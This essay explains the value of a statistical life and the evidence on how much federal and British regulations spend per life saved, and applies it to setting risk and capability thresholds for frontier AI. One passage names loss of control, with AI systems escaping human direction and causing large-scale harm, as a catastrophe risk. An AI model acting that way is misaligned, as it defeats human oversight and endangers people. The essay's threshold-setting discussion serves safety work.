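# Choosing acceptable risk thresholds for AI when regulators value lives inconsistently

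## What does it mean to put a value on a life, and what is a risk threshold?

Safety regulation prevents deaths but costs money, so regulators have to decide how much money preventing a death is worth. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, gives figures for federal rules ranging from $70,000 per life for a 1980 rule on space heaters to $132 million for a 1979 Food and Drug Administration rule. Researchers dispute how much of such variation is real.

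Governments and companies now face the same decision about artificial intelligence. The most capable systems might help someone start an epidemic or disable a power grid, and somebody has to choose how large a chance of that is acceptable. A regulator who wants to treat AI like other dangerous things must first choose which one to compare it to, the space heater at $70,000 or the hazard at $132 million.

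### Statistical lives

Most safety measures slightly reduce the risk to many people. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying next year from some pollutant, and that each would pay $120 to eliminate that risk. Removing the pollutant would avoid 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 expected death, and the group would pay 100,000 × $120 = $12 million in total. Economists call the one expected death a statistical life, and the $12 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same figure: $120 ÷ 0.00001 = $12 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses the same calculation with $100 per person, which gives a VSL of $10 million.

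"Expected" here means an average. If the 100,000 risks are independent, the pollutant would have had a 37 percent chance of killing nobody that year and a 26 percent chance of killing two or more people. Nobody can tell beforehand whose life the measure will save, and often nobody can tell afterward either.

The VSL, as EPA states, is therefore not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. British officials use a counterpart, the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives the same warning and adds that the VPF is not for emergencies or rescues. EPA at one point proposed dropping the word "life" because it made people think of a mugger's "Your money or your life!" The agency preferred to quote dollars per "micro-risk", a one in a million chance of dying. A VSL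 of $12 million is the same quantity as $12 per micro-risk.

The VSL also applies only to small risks. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, define it as the "local tradeoff rate between fatality risk and money", so it cannot simply be scaled up to large risks. Someone who pays $120 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $1.2 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, since most people do not have that much money.

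Some critics think economists escape criticism too easily by distinguishing a risk from a life. Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *The $6.1 Million Question*, imagine a television show whose contestants each go through 100 stunts, with a 1 in 100 chance of death in each. About four contestants in eleven survive. They argue that the VSL prices the survivors' experience of bearing risks that add up to one statistical life, but not the deaths of the other seven. This is true, but a regulator writing a rule cannot know in advance who will die, and everyone faces the same prospect when the regulator decides. The show is also an odd test of the VSL, since a 63 percent chance of dying is far outside the range where the figure applies. Ackerman and Heinzerling's better point is that the VSL measures only what people would pay for their own safety. Most people also care whether strangers live, which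 the standard figure leaves out.

### How economists estimate the figure

Much of the evidence comes from wages. Workers want more pay for a more dangerous job, other things being equal, and the size of the premium shows how they trade money against risk. In Kniesner and Viscusi's example, workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job with one more death per 10,000 workers. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and one more would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Studies have to separate the premium for danger from everything else that affects wages. Executives, for example, earn more than production workers and are also safer, so a simple comparison would suggest that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs. Economists therefore regress wages on fatality rates while controlling for age, education, non-fatal injury risk, industry and occupation.

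The main alternative is to ask people, in carefully designed surveys, how much they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Surveys can cover hazards that wages don't reflect. Their weakness is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

Kniesner and Viscusi report a collection of 1,025 wage-based and other estimates from 68 publications, with a mean of $12.0 million and a median of $9.7 million in 2015 dollars. Official figures are similar. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes rose. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their study.

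The British evidence is thinner. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that the VPF then in use, £1.6 million in 2010 prices, came from a very small survey in the 1990s. The wage method also has problems. Ackerman and Heinzerling point to studies in which the premium for working women was five times that for men, and they suspect that some low estimates reflect workers' weak bargaining position more than their attitude to death. These problems are reasons to treat any single VSL as a rough figure, but they are far too small to explain a gap like the one between $70,000 and $132 million, a factor of almost 1,900.

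### Reading a value off a decision

The VSL reflects what people would pay for safety, which can differ from what a safety measure costs. The cost per life saved is the measure's net cost divided by the number of deaths analysts expect it to prevent. Suppose guard rails on a mountain road cost $5 million and, over the time they last, will prevent $1 million in vehicle damage and, on average, 0.5 deaths. The net cost is $4 million, so the cost per life saved is $4 million ÷ 0.5 = $8 million.

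If the county builds the rails, its decision makes sense on these numbers only if a life is worth at least $8 million. That minimum is the implied value of life, the lowest value per life at which a decision actually made would be worth its cost. If the county also rejects rails on a second stretch of road, where they would cost $20 million per life saved, that decision makes sense only if a life is worth less than $20 million. An outsider can conclude that the county acts as if a life were worth between $8 million and $20 million, although no official named a figure.

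Analysts sometimes divide by years of life saved instead of lives saved. If the driver the rails save would have lived another 40 years, $8 million per life is $200,000 per life-year. If the driver had only five years left, it is $1.6 million per life-year. The two measures can rank the same projects differently, so governments that use both end up valuing lives inconsistently. The British guidance that Chilton and colleagues reviewed valued a life-year at £60,000 alongside the £1.6 million VPF. Leaving aside discounting and differences in price years, the two values agree only for someone who loses about 27 years of life. For a person with eight years to live, the VPF gives £1.6 million and the life-year value gives £480,000.

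When the US set a limit on arsenic in drinking water, the value placed on a life determined which limit looked justified. EPA used $6.1 million per life in 2000, and avoided deaths made up more than 90 percent of the benefits it counted. According to Ackerman and Heinzerling, benefits and costs were almost equal at 10 parts per billion, the limit the government adopted. The same analysis could have justified a limit of 3 parts per billion at $12 million per life, while at $3 million, costs would have far exceeded benefits even at 20 parts per billion. Someone who knew only the costs, the expected deaths and the final limit could therefore have inferred that the government was acting on a value of roughly $6 million per life.

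The $6 million is an average over the whole rule. Each further tightening usually costs more per life saved than the one before, so the last step down to 10 parts per billion probably implied a higher value. Officials may also have had reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as that people cannot easily choose their water supply. They may never have believed that a life was worth the amount their decision implies.

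An agency can also decline to use a value at all. Harvard's environmental law program (EELP) reports in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) that on January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar figure on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because, the agency said, its earlier estimates had given false precision. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that the costs it still counts are uncertain too. Their argument seems stronger, because doubt about a number is a reason to give a range, and an analysis that puts dollar figures on costs but not on health benefits will push toward weaker rules. HM Treasury likewise says of its own appraisals that leaving out risk to life in effect treats safety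 as worth nothing.

### Three ways to decide how safe is safe enough

Suppose that 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of dying because of it. On average, the plant kills 0.05 people a year. A regulator must decide whether to require a filter that costs $1 million a year and would halve the risk. The filter would prevent 0.025 deaths a year, at a cost of $40 million per life saved.

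A regulator who weighs costs against benefits rejects the filter, because with a VSL of $12 million it brings $300,000 of benefit a year and costs $1 million.

Another regulator might apply a fixed limit on risk and ignore the cost. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for any resident, the plant already complies and the owner doesn't have to install the filter. If the limit is 1 in 30,000, the plant exceeds it. The filter would lower the risk to 1 in 40,000, so the owner must install it, whether it costs $40 million per life saved or any other amount.

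The third approach requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, trace it to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Regulators usually combine it with two fixed limits. Above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead, whatever the cost of making it safer. Below the lower limit, the owner doesn't have to do anything more. In between, the owner must keep cutting the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The filter costs a little over three times its benefit, so the owner can leave it out if "grossly" means twice, but must install it if it means ten times. Critics of ALARP call it vague because of ambiguities like this.

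Weighing costs against benefits with one VSL gives every industry the same price per life, but it can leave a few people facing a high risk because protecting them is expensive. A uniform risk limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, but the price per life then varies because meeting the limit costs far more in some industries than in others. A regulator generally cannot have equal limits and equal prices at once, so some of the variation in cost per life may come from protecting people equally rather than from valuing their lives inconsistently.

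The 1 in 20,000 in this example is an individual risk, meaning one person's yearly chance of being killed by a given hazard. It doesn't measure how many people could die at once, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. A slow leak at the plant that kills one of the 1,000 residents about every 20 years poses the same individual risk as a tank with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of exploding and killing all of them. Both average 0.05 deaths a year. They differ in societal risk, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a given number of people. For 1,000 deaths, that chance is 1 in 20,000 with the tank and practically zero with the leak. Many regulators set separate limits for individual and societal risk.

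### Limits on risk and limits on capability

The catastrophes considered here come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Koessler and colleagues list a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon with a system's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction and do large-scale harm on their own. These are all more like the tank than the leak. They could also harm people anywhere, which makes individual risk a poor guide. Many regulators in other industries accept an individual risk of one in a million per year, which across eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

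A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead as it is. For AI, one threshold might be that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by more than some fraction of a percentage point. People can attempt such attacks without AI, so it usually makes sense to limit the marginal risk, which is the part the system adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating this increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent increase in shark attack deaths.

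A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Developers can test for this before release. But a capability is only a stand-in for risk, because how many people die also depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how competent they are, and how well the rest of society has prepared.

The two kinds of threshold can work together. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map the steps by which a capability could lead to deaths, and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. They would have companies rely mainly on the capability threshold for the few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training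 run or release a model, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

Without the first step, a company may set its biological threshold where the risk is a hundred times greater than at its cyber threshold and have no way to notice, because it lacks a common unit, such as expected deaths, for comparing the two. The company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states that level, just as the county's decision about guard rails implied a value for a life.

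## How much does the cost of saving a life vary between regulations, and how much of the variation is real?

The usual evidence that the cost of saving a life varies widely between regulations is a table in John Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986). Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new federal rules, and he wanted a record of past rules to compare new ones with. He looked for every federal rule aimed at preventing deaths for which agencies had published reasonably complete estimates of risks, benefits and costs, and found 44. Agencies had adopted 26, rejected 8, and were still considering 10.

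The table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, runs from $100,000 to $72 billion per life in 1984 dollars. These are some of its rows:

| Rule | Year | Status | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering columns | 1967 | Adopted | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Unvented space heaters | 1980 | Adopted | 63 | $100,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | 1979 | Adopted | 322 | $300,000 |
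| Car side doors | 1970 | Adopted | 480 | $1.3 million |
| Asbestos at work, first rule | 1972 | Adopted | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Asbestos at work, later rule | 1986 | Adopted | 75 | $89.3 million |
| Arsenic at work | 1978 | Adopted | 12 | $92.5 million |
| DES, a growth hormone in cattle feed | 1979 | Adopted | 68 | $132 million |
| Arsenic from glass manufacturing | 1986 | Rejected | 0.25 | $142 million |
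| Formaldehyde at work | 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The space heater rule and the ban on DES are the ones that ACUS put at $70,000 and $132 million.

Morrall started with what each agency had predicted when it made its decision. He subtracted savings such as avoided property damage from the cost, and he counted 50 avoided hospitalizations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one avoided death. Some rules cost money long before they save anyone, so he discounted both future costs and lives at 10 percent a year. In 12 cases he replaced the agency's estimate of the risk with one from a published study he thought more reliable. When an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident of a particular kind, he often assumed it would prevent only about half.

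The $72 billion figure for the formaldehyde proposal is the least informative number in the table because it depends on Morrall's estimate that the rule would prevent one death per century. If it would prevent one per decade, the cost per life would fall to $7.2 billion. Among the adopted rules, the cost per life ranges from $100,000 to $132 million. Even after setting aside the DES ban as an outlier, Morrall found that the workplace arsenic rule cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life as the steering column rule.

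Among the adopted rules, the 12 that deal with accidents cost at most $1.8 million per life saved, while the 14 that deal with cancer all cost at least $2.8 million, except the drinking water rule. When Morrall added the rules still under consideration, the median was $500,000 per life for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules. At those medians, $1 billion would save 2,000 people through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules. Morrall attributed much of the difference to the law. Congress had told the safety agencies to write rules that were "reasonable" or "practicable", while the statutes on carcinogens required absolute or nearly absolute protection.

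A government can value lives consistently and still adopt rules with a wide range of costs per life saved. An agency that valued every life at $5 million would adopt both the steering columns and the side doors, because both cost less than that per life saved. It would be inconsistent only if it adopted a rule that cost more than $5 million per life and rejected another that cost less. Morrall's table contains no such pair, because the most expensive rule that agencies adopted cost $132 million per life and the cheapest one they rejected cost $142 million. These 34 decisions alone are therefore consistent with a federal government that valued every life at the same amount, somewhere between $132 million and $142 million.

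Morrall counted 16 careful studies of what people would pay for their own safety, and their estimates ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life. Ten of the 26 adopted rules cost at least $19 million per life saved. Showing that the money could have done more good elsewhere, however, also requires finding cheap ways of saving lives that the country had left unused, and these rarely appear in a list of federal rules.

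### The 60,000 lives

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) searched much more widely, collecting published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations, advice on quitting smoking, airplane safety, fire prevention and controls on benzene and radiation. The original studies had used different methods, so the team revised the published figures, where necessary and feasible, to fit one definition, the net cost per year of life saved. Tengs gives an example in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank. Americans spent about $253 million a year on heart transplants, which added about 1,600 years to patients' lives, so each year of life saved cost $158,000.

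The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control, which is almost 150 times the median for medicine. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost more than $10 billion per life-year saved.

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and John Graham then asked how many more people the same money could save. They used the 185 measures that had national data on costs and effects. For each one, they estimated the percentage of the target population that received it in 1992. For cervical cancer screening, for example, they asked two experts in the disease. They used the costs, effects and percentages to calculate current spending and the number of lives it saved.

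Tengs and Graham then calculated how to reallocate the money to save as many lives as possible. Suppose a pollution control costs $30 million a year and prevents one death, while a screening program that reaches half of the people who need it could be expanded to prevent more deaths for $500,000 each. Moving the $30 million to screening would allow one death and prevent 60. Tengs and Graham found that reallocating money this way across all 185 measures could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same total spending. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less a year.

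More than half of the 60,000 additional lives a year came from medicine. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, calculated from Tengs's doctoral thesis that only about 5 percent came from toxin control, and that EPA could have saved less than 2 percent by rearranging its own rules. Tengs herself told the Senate that the two studies had not analyzed the output of the regulatory system. Yet when Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", many people took this to mean that regulation was killing 60,000 Americans a year. Robert Hahn, who edited the book containing the chapter, also described it in his introduction as a study of regulations.

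### Money that nobody was spending

Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, also checked which measures had taken effect. Ninety of the 185 were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Thirty-one were bans on particular asbestos products. EPA never issued ten of these bans, and a court struck down the other 21 in 1991. In the larger collection of 587, nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency implemented any of the nine. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would cost $99 billion per life-year saved.

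This matters a great deal for the 60,200 figure, because a government can't reallocate money that nobody is spending. Tengs told the Senate that the calculation had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. It therefore treated at least 59 environmental measures that no agency had required as if somebody were paying for them. She explained that companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily, and that the experts she and Graham had interviewed thought so.

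Heinzerling finds this implausible, because a company has little reason to spend millions per life-year on a benefit that goes to other people. She seems right about most of the list. Asbestos may be an exception, since lawsuits drove many manufacturers out of the business without a ban. But a company that drops a product to avoid lawsuits isn't spending money that a health department could use for vaccines. Tengs and Graham did not publish their implementation figures or answer Heinzerling's requests for them, so nobody outside the project can say how far the total would fall.

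The data also contained duplicates. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times among the 185 measures. In the larger collection, a ban on one kind of foam insulation cost $11,000 per life-year by one estimate and $220,000 by another, and the estimates for arsenic controls at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million. The two glass figures may describe a looser and a stricter version of the rule, because Morrall's table also has two entries for glass plants, one adopted and one rejected. The difference between the insulation figures is harder to explain. If two analysts can differ by a factor of 20 over the same ban, then an equally large difference between two rules may sometimes be due entirely to who made the estimates.

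These criticisms make the figure of 60,200 unreliable, but they don't affect the claim that some medical measures were very cheap and did not reach everyone who needed them. That claim is sound, and it is enough to show that the country was missing chances to save lives.

### Deaths that are decades away

Morrall's 10 percent discount rate made cancer rules look much more expensive than safety rules. Suppose a measure costs $10 million today and prevents one death. If the death would have happened this year, the cost per life saved is $10 million. If the death would have been from cancer in 20 years, discounting at 10 percent counts it as 1 ÷ 1.10²⁰, or about 0.15, of a death today. The cost per life saved then rises to about $67 million, even though the measure still costs $10 million and saves one person.

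| Discount rate | Death prevented now | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3% | $10 million | $18 million | $33 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $27 million | $70 million |
| 7% | $10 million | $39 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $67 million | $453 million |

Car safety rules suffer much less from this, because they start to prevent deaths as soon as people drive the cars.

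Counting life-years adds a second round of discounting. OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health* used a rate of 7 percent for most of its calculations. At that rate, OMB counted the 39 years that a 40-year-old crash survivor can expect to live as 13.3 years and the 75 years that a three-year-old can expect as 14.3, so the child's 36 additional years added one year to the count. Tengs and Graham used 5 percent, at which the last of 42 remaining years counts as about an eighth of a year.

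Heinzerling rejects any discounting of lives because lives, unlike money, can't earn interest. She argues that a person who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, though a 5 percent discount rate counts it as less than a quarter of one. She also calculates, correctly, that at 5 percent the deaths of a billion people in 500 years count for less than one death today.

Tengs and OMB both used the Keeler-Cretin paradox to defend discounting lives and money at the same rate. Suppose a city can save one life now for $10 million, or invest the money at 3 percent above inflation and have $18 million to spend in 20 years. If saving a life still costs $10 million then, the city will save 1.8 people instead of one. An analyst who discounts money but not lives must therefore prefer to wait, and will have the same reason to wait again in 20 years. In Morrall's simpler example, someone who discounts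 costs but not lives must prefer a rule that saves 100 people in ten years to an equally expensive rule that saves 99 people now.

Heinzerling answers that the cost of saving a life may rise, that only controlling pollution today can prevent the deaths in question, and that no real official would leave the money in the bank forever. The first answer is good. The second fails because the city could leave today's pollution alone and use the money later to save different people. The third fails because the paradox is meant to show that a method of valuation gives absurd advice, which it does whether or not anyone would follow that advice.

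Some discounting of lives seems right, but 10 percent is much too high. Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* takes roughly this position in reply to Heinzerling's earlier article *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), which discusses Morrall's table. He thinks she would have made a major contribution if she had argued for a lower positive rate instead of zero. Viscusi's *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007) recommends using the return on a riskless investment as the discount rate. It finds that failing to discount, or using a specially low rate for future generations, also leads to inconsistencies. OMB described the range of expert opinion as 3 to 7 percent.

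Rising incomes are also a reason to use an effective rate below 3 percent. People pay more for safety as they get richer, so a life saved in 20 years should be given a higher dollar value, before discounting, than a life saved now. If that value grows by 1.5 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the two partly cancel. A measure that costs $10 million and prevents a death in 20 years is then equivalent to one that costs about $13 million per life saved today, compared with Morrall's $67 million.

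Discounting affects how many of Morrall's rules cost more per life saved than the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million, which is about $4.6 million in 1984 dollars. At Morrall's 10 percent rate, 12 of the 26 adopted rules exceed that value, and all 12 are cancer rules. If each prevents deaths 20 years after the spending, ten of the 12 still exceed it at a 3 percent rate, and six do with no discounting. If the deaths are 40 years away, three exceed it at 3 percent and none do without discounting. These counts are only a rough test because the delay surely differs between carcinogens, but they show that whether a cancer rule costs more than this value can depend more on the discount rate and the delay than on anything the rule does.

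### Wrong risks, missing benefits and inflated costs

Halving the estimate of a risk doubles the cost per life saved, so Morrall's changes to the agencies' estimates matter too. Donohue reports that Heinzerling found Morrall's figures consistently less optimistic than those of the agencies issuing the rules, and not always well documented. Morrall argued in his defense that agencies tend to exaggerate what their rules achieve. For ethylene oxide, a gas used in sterilizing, the workplace regulator OSHA had extrapolated from an animal experiment. Morrall instead used an EPA estimate based on human data, which seems reasonable.

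He also believed that his cancer figures were still too favorable to the rules, because agencies build several cautious assumptions into their risk estimates and he had corrected only the most obvious. Heinzerling thinks the risk estimates may instead be too low, because most of the human studies behind them followed white male workers, and children, old people and the sick may be more vulnerable. Both could be right about different substances, in which case the errors would widen the apparent spread without favoring either side.

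Omitting other benefits makes rules on toxic chemicals look worse relative to safety rules. A chemical that causes cancer may also damage the lungs, the nerves or an unborn child, and may poison a river. Analysts can often put a number only on the cancers, so they divide the rule's whole cost by the cancer deaths it prevents. Tengs and colleagues counted only years of life. Morrall allowed for injuries and illnesses, but only where an agency had estimated them. For car safety this works fairly well. For a 1995 rule on protecting people's heads in crashes, OMB subtracted between $220 million and $324 million for avoided injuries from the annual cost of $640 million before it calculated a cost per life. It had no comparable figures for the lung damage and ecological harm that an EPA rule on nitrogen oxides would prevent, and it warned that such gaps may make a rule look substantially more expensive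 per life than it is.

Cost estimates are often wrong as well. *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (Ackerman 2006) reviews studies that compared predicted costs with what companies actually spent. OSHA's consultants expected a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride to cost about $1 billion, but the actual cost was around a quarter of OSHA's estimate because the industry quickly developed cheaper technology. In one comparison of 28 cost predictions for environmental regulations, 14 were more than 25 percent too high and three were more than 25 percent too low. Regulators get much of their information from the companies they regulate, which benefit from exaggerating costs, and analysts struggle to foresee inventions.

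In 2005 OMB published a contrary review of 47 rules, which found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs in 22 cases, underestimated it in 14 and been roughly right in 11. Ackerman calculates that an imbalance at least this large would turn up 19 percent of the time if agencies had no bias. He also notes that OMB found overestimates of benefits much more often than overestimates of costs. The review therefore gives little reason to doubt that predicted costs tend to be too high. But they are usually too high by tens of percent, and the overestimate for vinyl chloride was unusually large.

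Together, these errors could greatly overstate a rule's cost per life saved. Morrall's table puts the workplace arsenic rule at $92.5 million per life. Assuming a delay of 20 years, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers that to about $25 million. If companies also spent only a quarter of what OSHA predicted, the figure falls to $6.2 million, and if the risk was also twice what Morrall assumed, it falls to $3.1 million, which is within the range of what people would pay for their own safety. No one has shown that all three errors affected this rule. But an adopted cancer rule that looks 20 times too expensive in the table could be worth its cost, while the formaldehyde proposal, at $72 billion, could not.

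### Averages hide the last step

Most published figures, like the $6 million for arsenic in drinking water, are averages over a whole rule. A regulator deciding how strict to be needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of each additional life saved by making the rule a little stricter.

OSHA's proposal on explosive grain dust would cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved, but the cost differs between large and small elevators. Morrall noted that large export elevators would account for most of the lives saved, while small country elevators would bear most of the cost. Suppose the large elevators account for three of the four lives saved each year and $3 million of the $11 million cost. Covering only them costs $1 million per life. Adding the small elevators saves one more life for $8 million. A regulator willing to pay up to $5 million per life might accept the whole rule based on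 its average, even though adding the small elevators exceeds that limit.

Average costs therefore tend to hide waste in rules that look cheap. Costs can rise steeply when a regulator tightens control of the same hazard. In Morrall's table, OSHA's first asbestos rule, in 1972, cost $7.4 million per life saved, and its 1986 asbestos rule cost $89.3 million.

Averages can also make reallocation look easier than it is. Once every new car has a collapsible steering column, moving more money into car safety won't save any more lives at $100,000 each. OMB said of its own ranking that it may be infeasible to adopt "more" of a rule that scores well. Tengs and Graham tried to account for this by estimating how many people each measure had yet to reach. But those people are often the hardest to reach, so in a screening program, for example, screening the next person may cost much more than screening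 the last.

### What survives

Donohue separates Heinzerling's corrections to Morrall's table into two stages. Morrall had judged 22 of the 44 rules not worth their cost. When Heinzerling allowed for rules that agencies never adopted and for Morrall's changes to the risk estimates, that number fell to 11. When she also stopped discounting, it fell to two. Donohue accepts much of the first stage and rejects the second. He concludes that roughly a quarter of the rules were probably bad investments, which he calls interesting but perhaps not the endorsement of regulation that Heinzerling was looking for.

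Morrall replied in *Saving Lives* (2003) with a new list of 76 regulatory actions that the federal government issued between 1967 and 2001, which answers the complaint about rules that never took effect. He says that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He again found that the cost per life saved varied widely, and that it was lower for rules against accidents and cardiovascular disease than for rules against cancer. The cardiovascular result suggests that high costs are not common to all health regulation.

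A lower discount rate narrows the gap in cost per life saved between safety and cancer regulations but doesn't close it. The medians in Morrall's first table were 75 times apart. With a 3 percent rate and a 20-year delay, they are about 20 times apart. The gap between the steering column and workplace arsenic rules falls from a factor of more than 900 to about 250.

Rules from the 1990s point to a similar range. OMB ranked ten that agencies issued between 1995 and 2000. Two saved more money than they cost, and the estimates for two drinking water rules also began below zero. The other six ranged from about $50,000 per life-year for the head protection rule to $1.16 million for a workplace limit on the solvent methylene chloride, a factor of about 23. The sample was not random, and OMB had reviewed all ten rules before agencies issued them, so the full range was probably wider.

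The cost per life saved also varies among regulations that don't concern cancer. *Regressive Effects of Regulation* (Thomas, 2012) describes a proposal to put rear-view cameras in all new cars, which the US Department of Transportation later adopted. About 228 people a year died when drivers backed into them, and the cameras would prevent between 95 and 112 of those deaths for about $2.7 billion. That is at least $24 million per life, four times the value the department was using. The same department's head protection rule cost between $610,000 and $730,000 per life on the same simple calculation, without subtracting injuries or discounting. After adjusting for inflation, the camera rule cost more than 20 times as much per life saved as the head protection rule.

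Heinzerling's main objections don't apply to that comparison, because both rules took effect, both prevent accidents, and neither estimate relied on extrapolating from animals. The cameras failed a cost-benefit test that used the department's own value of a life, but they may still have been worth having for other reasons, since 44 percent of the victims were under five and parents were often driving.

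The variation is real but much smaller than the famous tables suggest. The figures of billions per life saved are for proposals that agencies mostly never carried out. Among measures that governments adopted, a roughly 20-fold gap in cost per life saved between one kind of hazard and another is well supported, and gaps of a few hundredfold probably exist at the extremes. Measurement errors could explain many individual 20-fold gaps, but they would have to favor safety rules almost every time to explain the general pattern.

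The law explains much of the remaining variation. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) describes a study by Maureen Cropper and George Van Houtven of EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants such as benzene. Before 1987, EPA seems to have considered costs, although the Clean Air Act forbade it, and its rules cost $15 million per life saved. Then a court required tighter controls, and the cost rose to $194 million for each case of cancer avoided. It rose because EPA could no longer stop when saving another life became too expensive, not because the agency had come to value lives 13 times as highly.

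### The values that agencies use now

Federal agencies no longer disagree much about the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, the Department of Health and Human Services uses a central figure of roughly $13 million, and EPA's value is almost $12 million when adjusted for inflation but not for higher incomes. This difference of about a fifth is too small to explain a 20-fold gap in what their rules cost per life saved.

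British authorities differ by more, even on the value of a year of life in good health. The Treasury has for some years valued one at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service in England should pay for a treatment, has long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year, and in December 2025 the government announced that it would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. At £50,000 per healthy year, a public project passes the Treasury's test, but a new drug would normally fail NICE's.

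The two numbers do measure different things. The Treasury estimates what people would pay for better health, while NICE has to protect a limited health budget, in which money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. But if people value a healthy year at £70,000 and the health service can provide more of them at half that price, Britain could improve health by moving money into the health service from projects that only just pass the Treasury's test. Separate budgets prevent this, and they have a similar effect in transport, where Britain spends more to save a life on its railways than on its roads.

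The most important recent change in the United States came in January 2026, when EPA stopped putting a dollar figure on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, and so stopped applying the agreed value of a life to them. *Cost Benefit Boomerang*, an earlier American Prospect article about conservative efforts to get EPA to drop these benefits, reported that cutting fine particles alone had supplied more than half of the calculated benefits of all federal regulation over the previous decade. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005) cites White House estimates that major EPA rules from 1993 to 2003 cost $22 billion to $24 billion and brought benefits of $38 billion to $132 billion, mostly from cutting fine particles. Leaving out half of those benefits would reduce the low estimate to $19 billion, which is less than the costs, even though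 the air would be just as clean and the rules would save just as many lives.

Ackerman and colleagues have argued for years that nobody can meaningfully express the value of a life in dollars, and they wanted agencies to protect people without waiting for such a calculation. Graham (2008), in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, defended the calculation, partly because it had helped him push for stronger rules, including rules on diesel exhaust and coal plant pollution, when he ran OMB's regulatory office from 2001 to 2006. EPA has now removed the dollar value of the deaths avoided, as Ackerman and colleagues would have liked, but it has kept the dollar value of the costs, which takes away the argument Graham relied on.

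If EPA was worried about false precision, it could have published a range, as OMB did for one of its ten rules, which limited chemical by-products of disinfecting drinking water. OMB did not know whether the rule would save 5,130 life-years a year or none, and it published a cost per life-year ranging from less than zero to infinity.

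## Why is more spent per life on railways than on roads?

British and American officials place the same value on preventing a death on the railway as on the road, but both countries have ordered rail safety systems that cost many times that value for each life they save. The best documented of these systems brake a train automatically when the driver makes a mistake. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) sets out their costs and benefits.

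A train takes much longer to stop than a car, so a train driver who misses a red signal may notice too late to avoid a collision. Any one driver very rarely misses a signal, but on a large network somebody eventually will. Missed red signals caused 61 of the 167 fatal collisions and derailments with a known cause in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. Excessive speed caused another 23.

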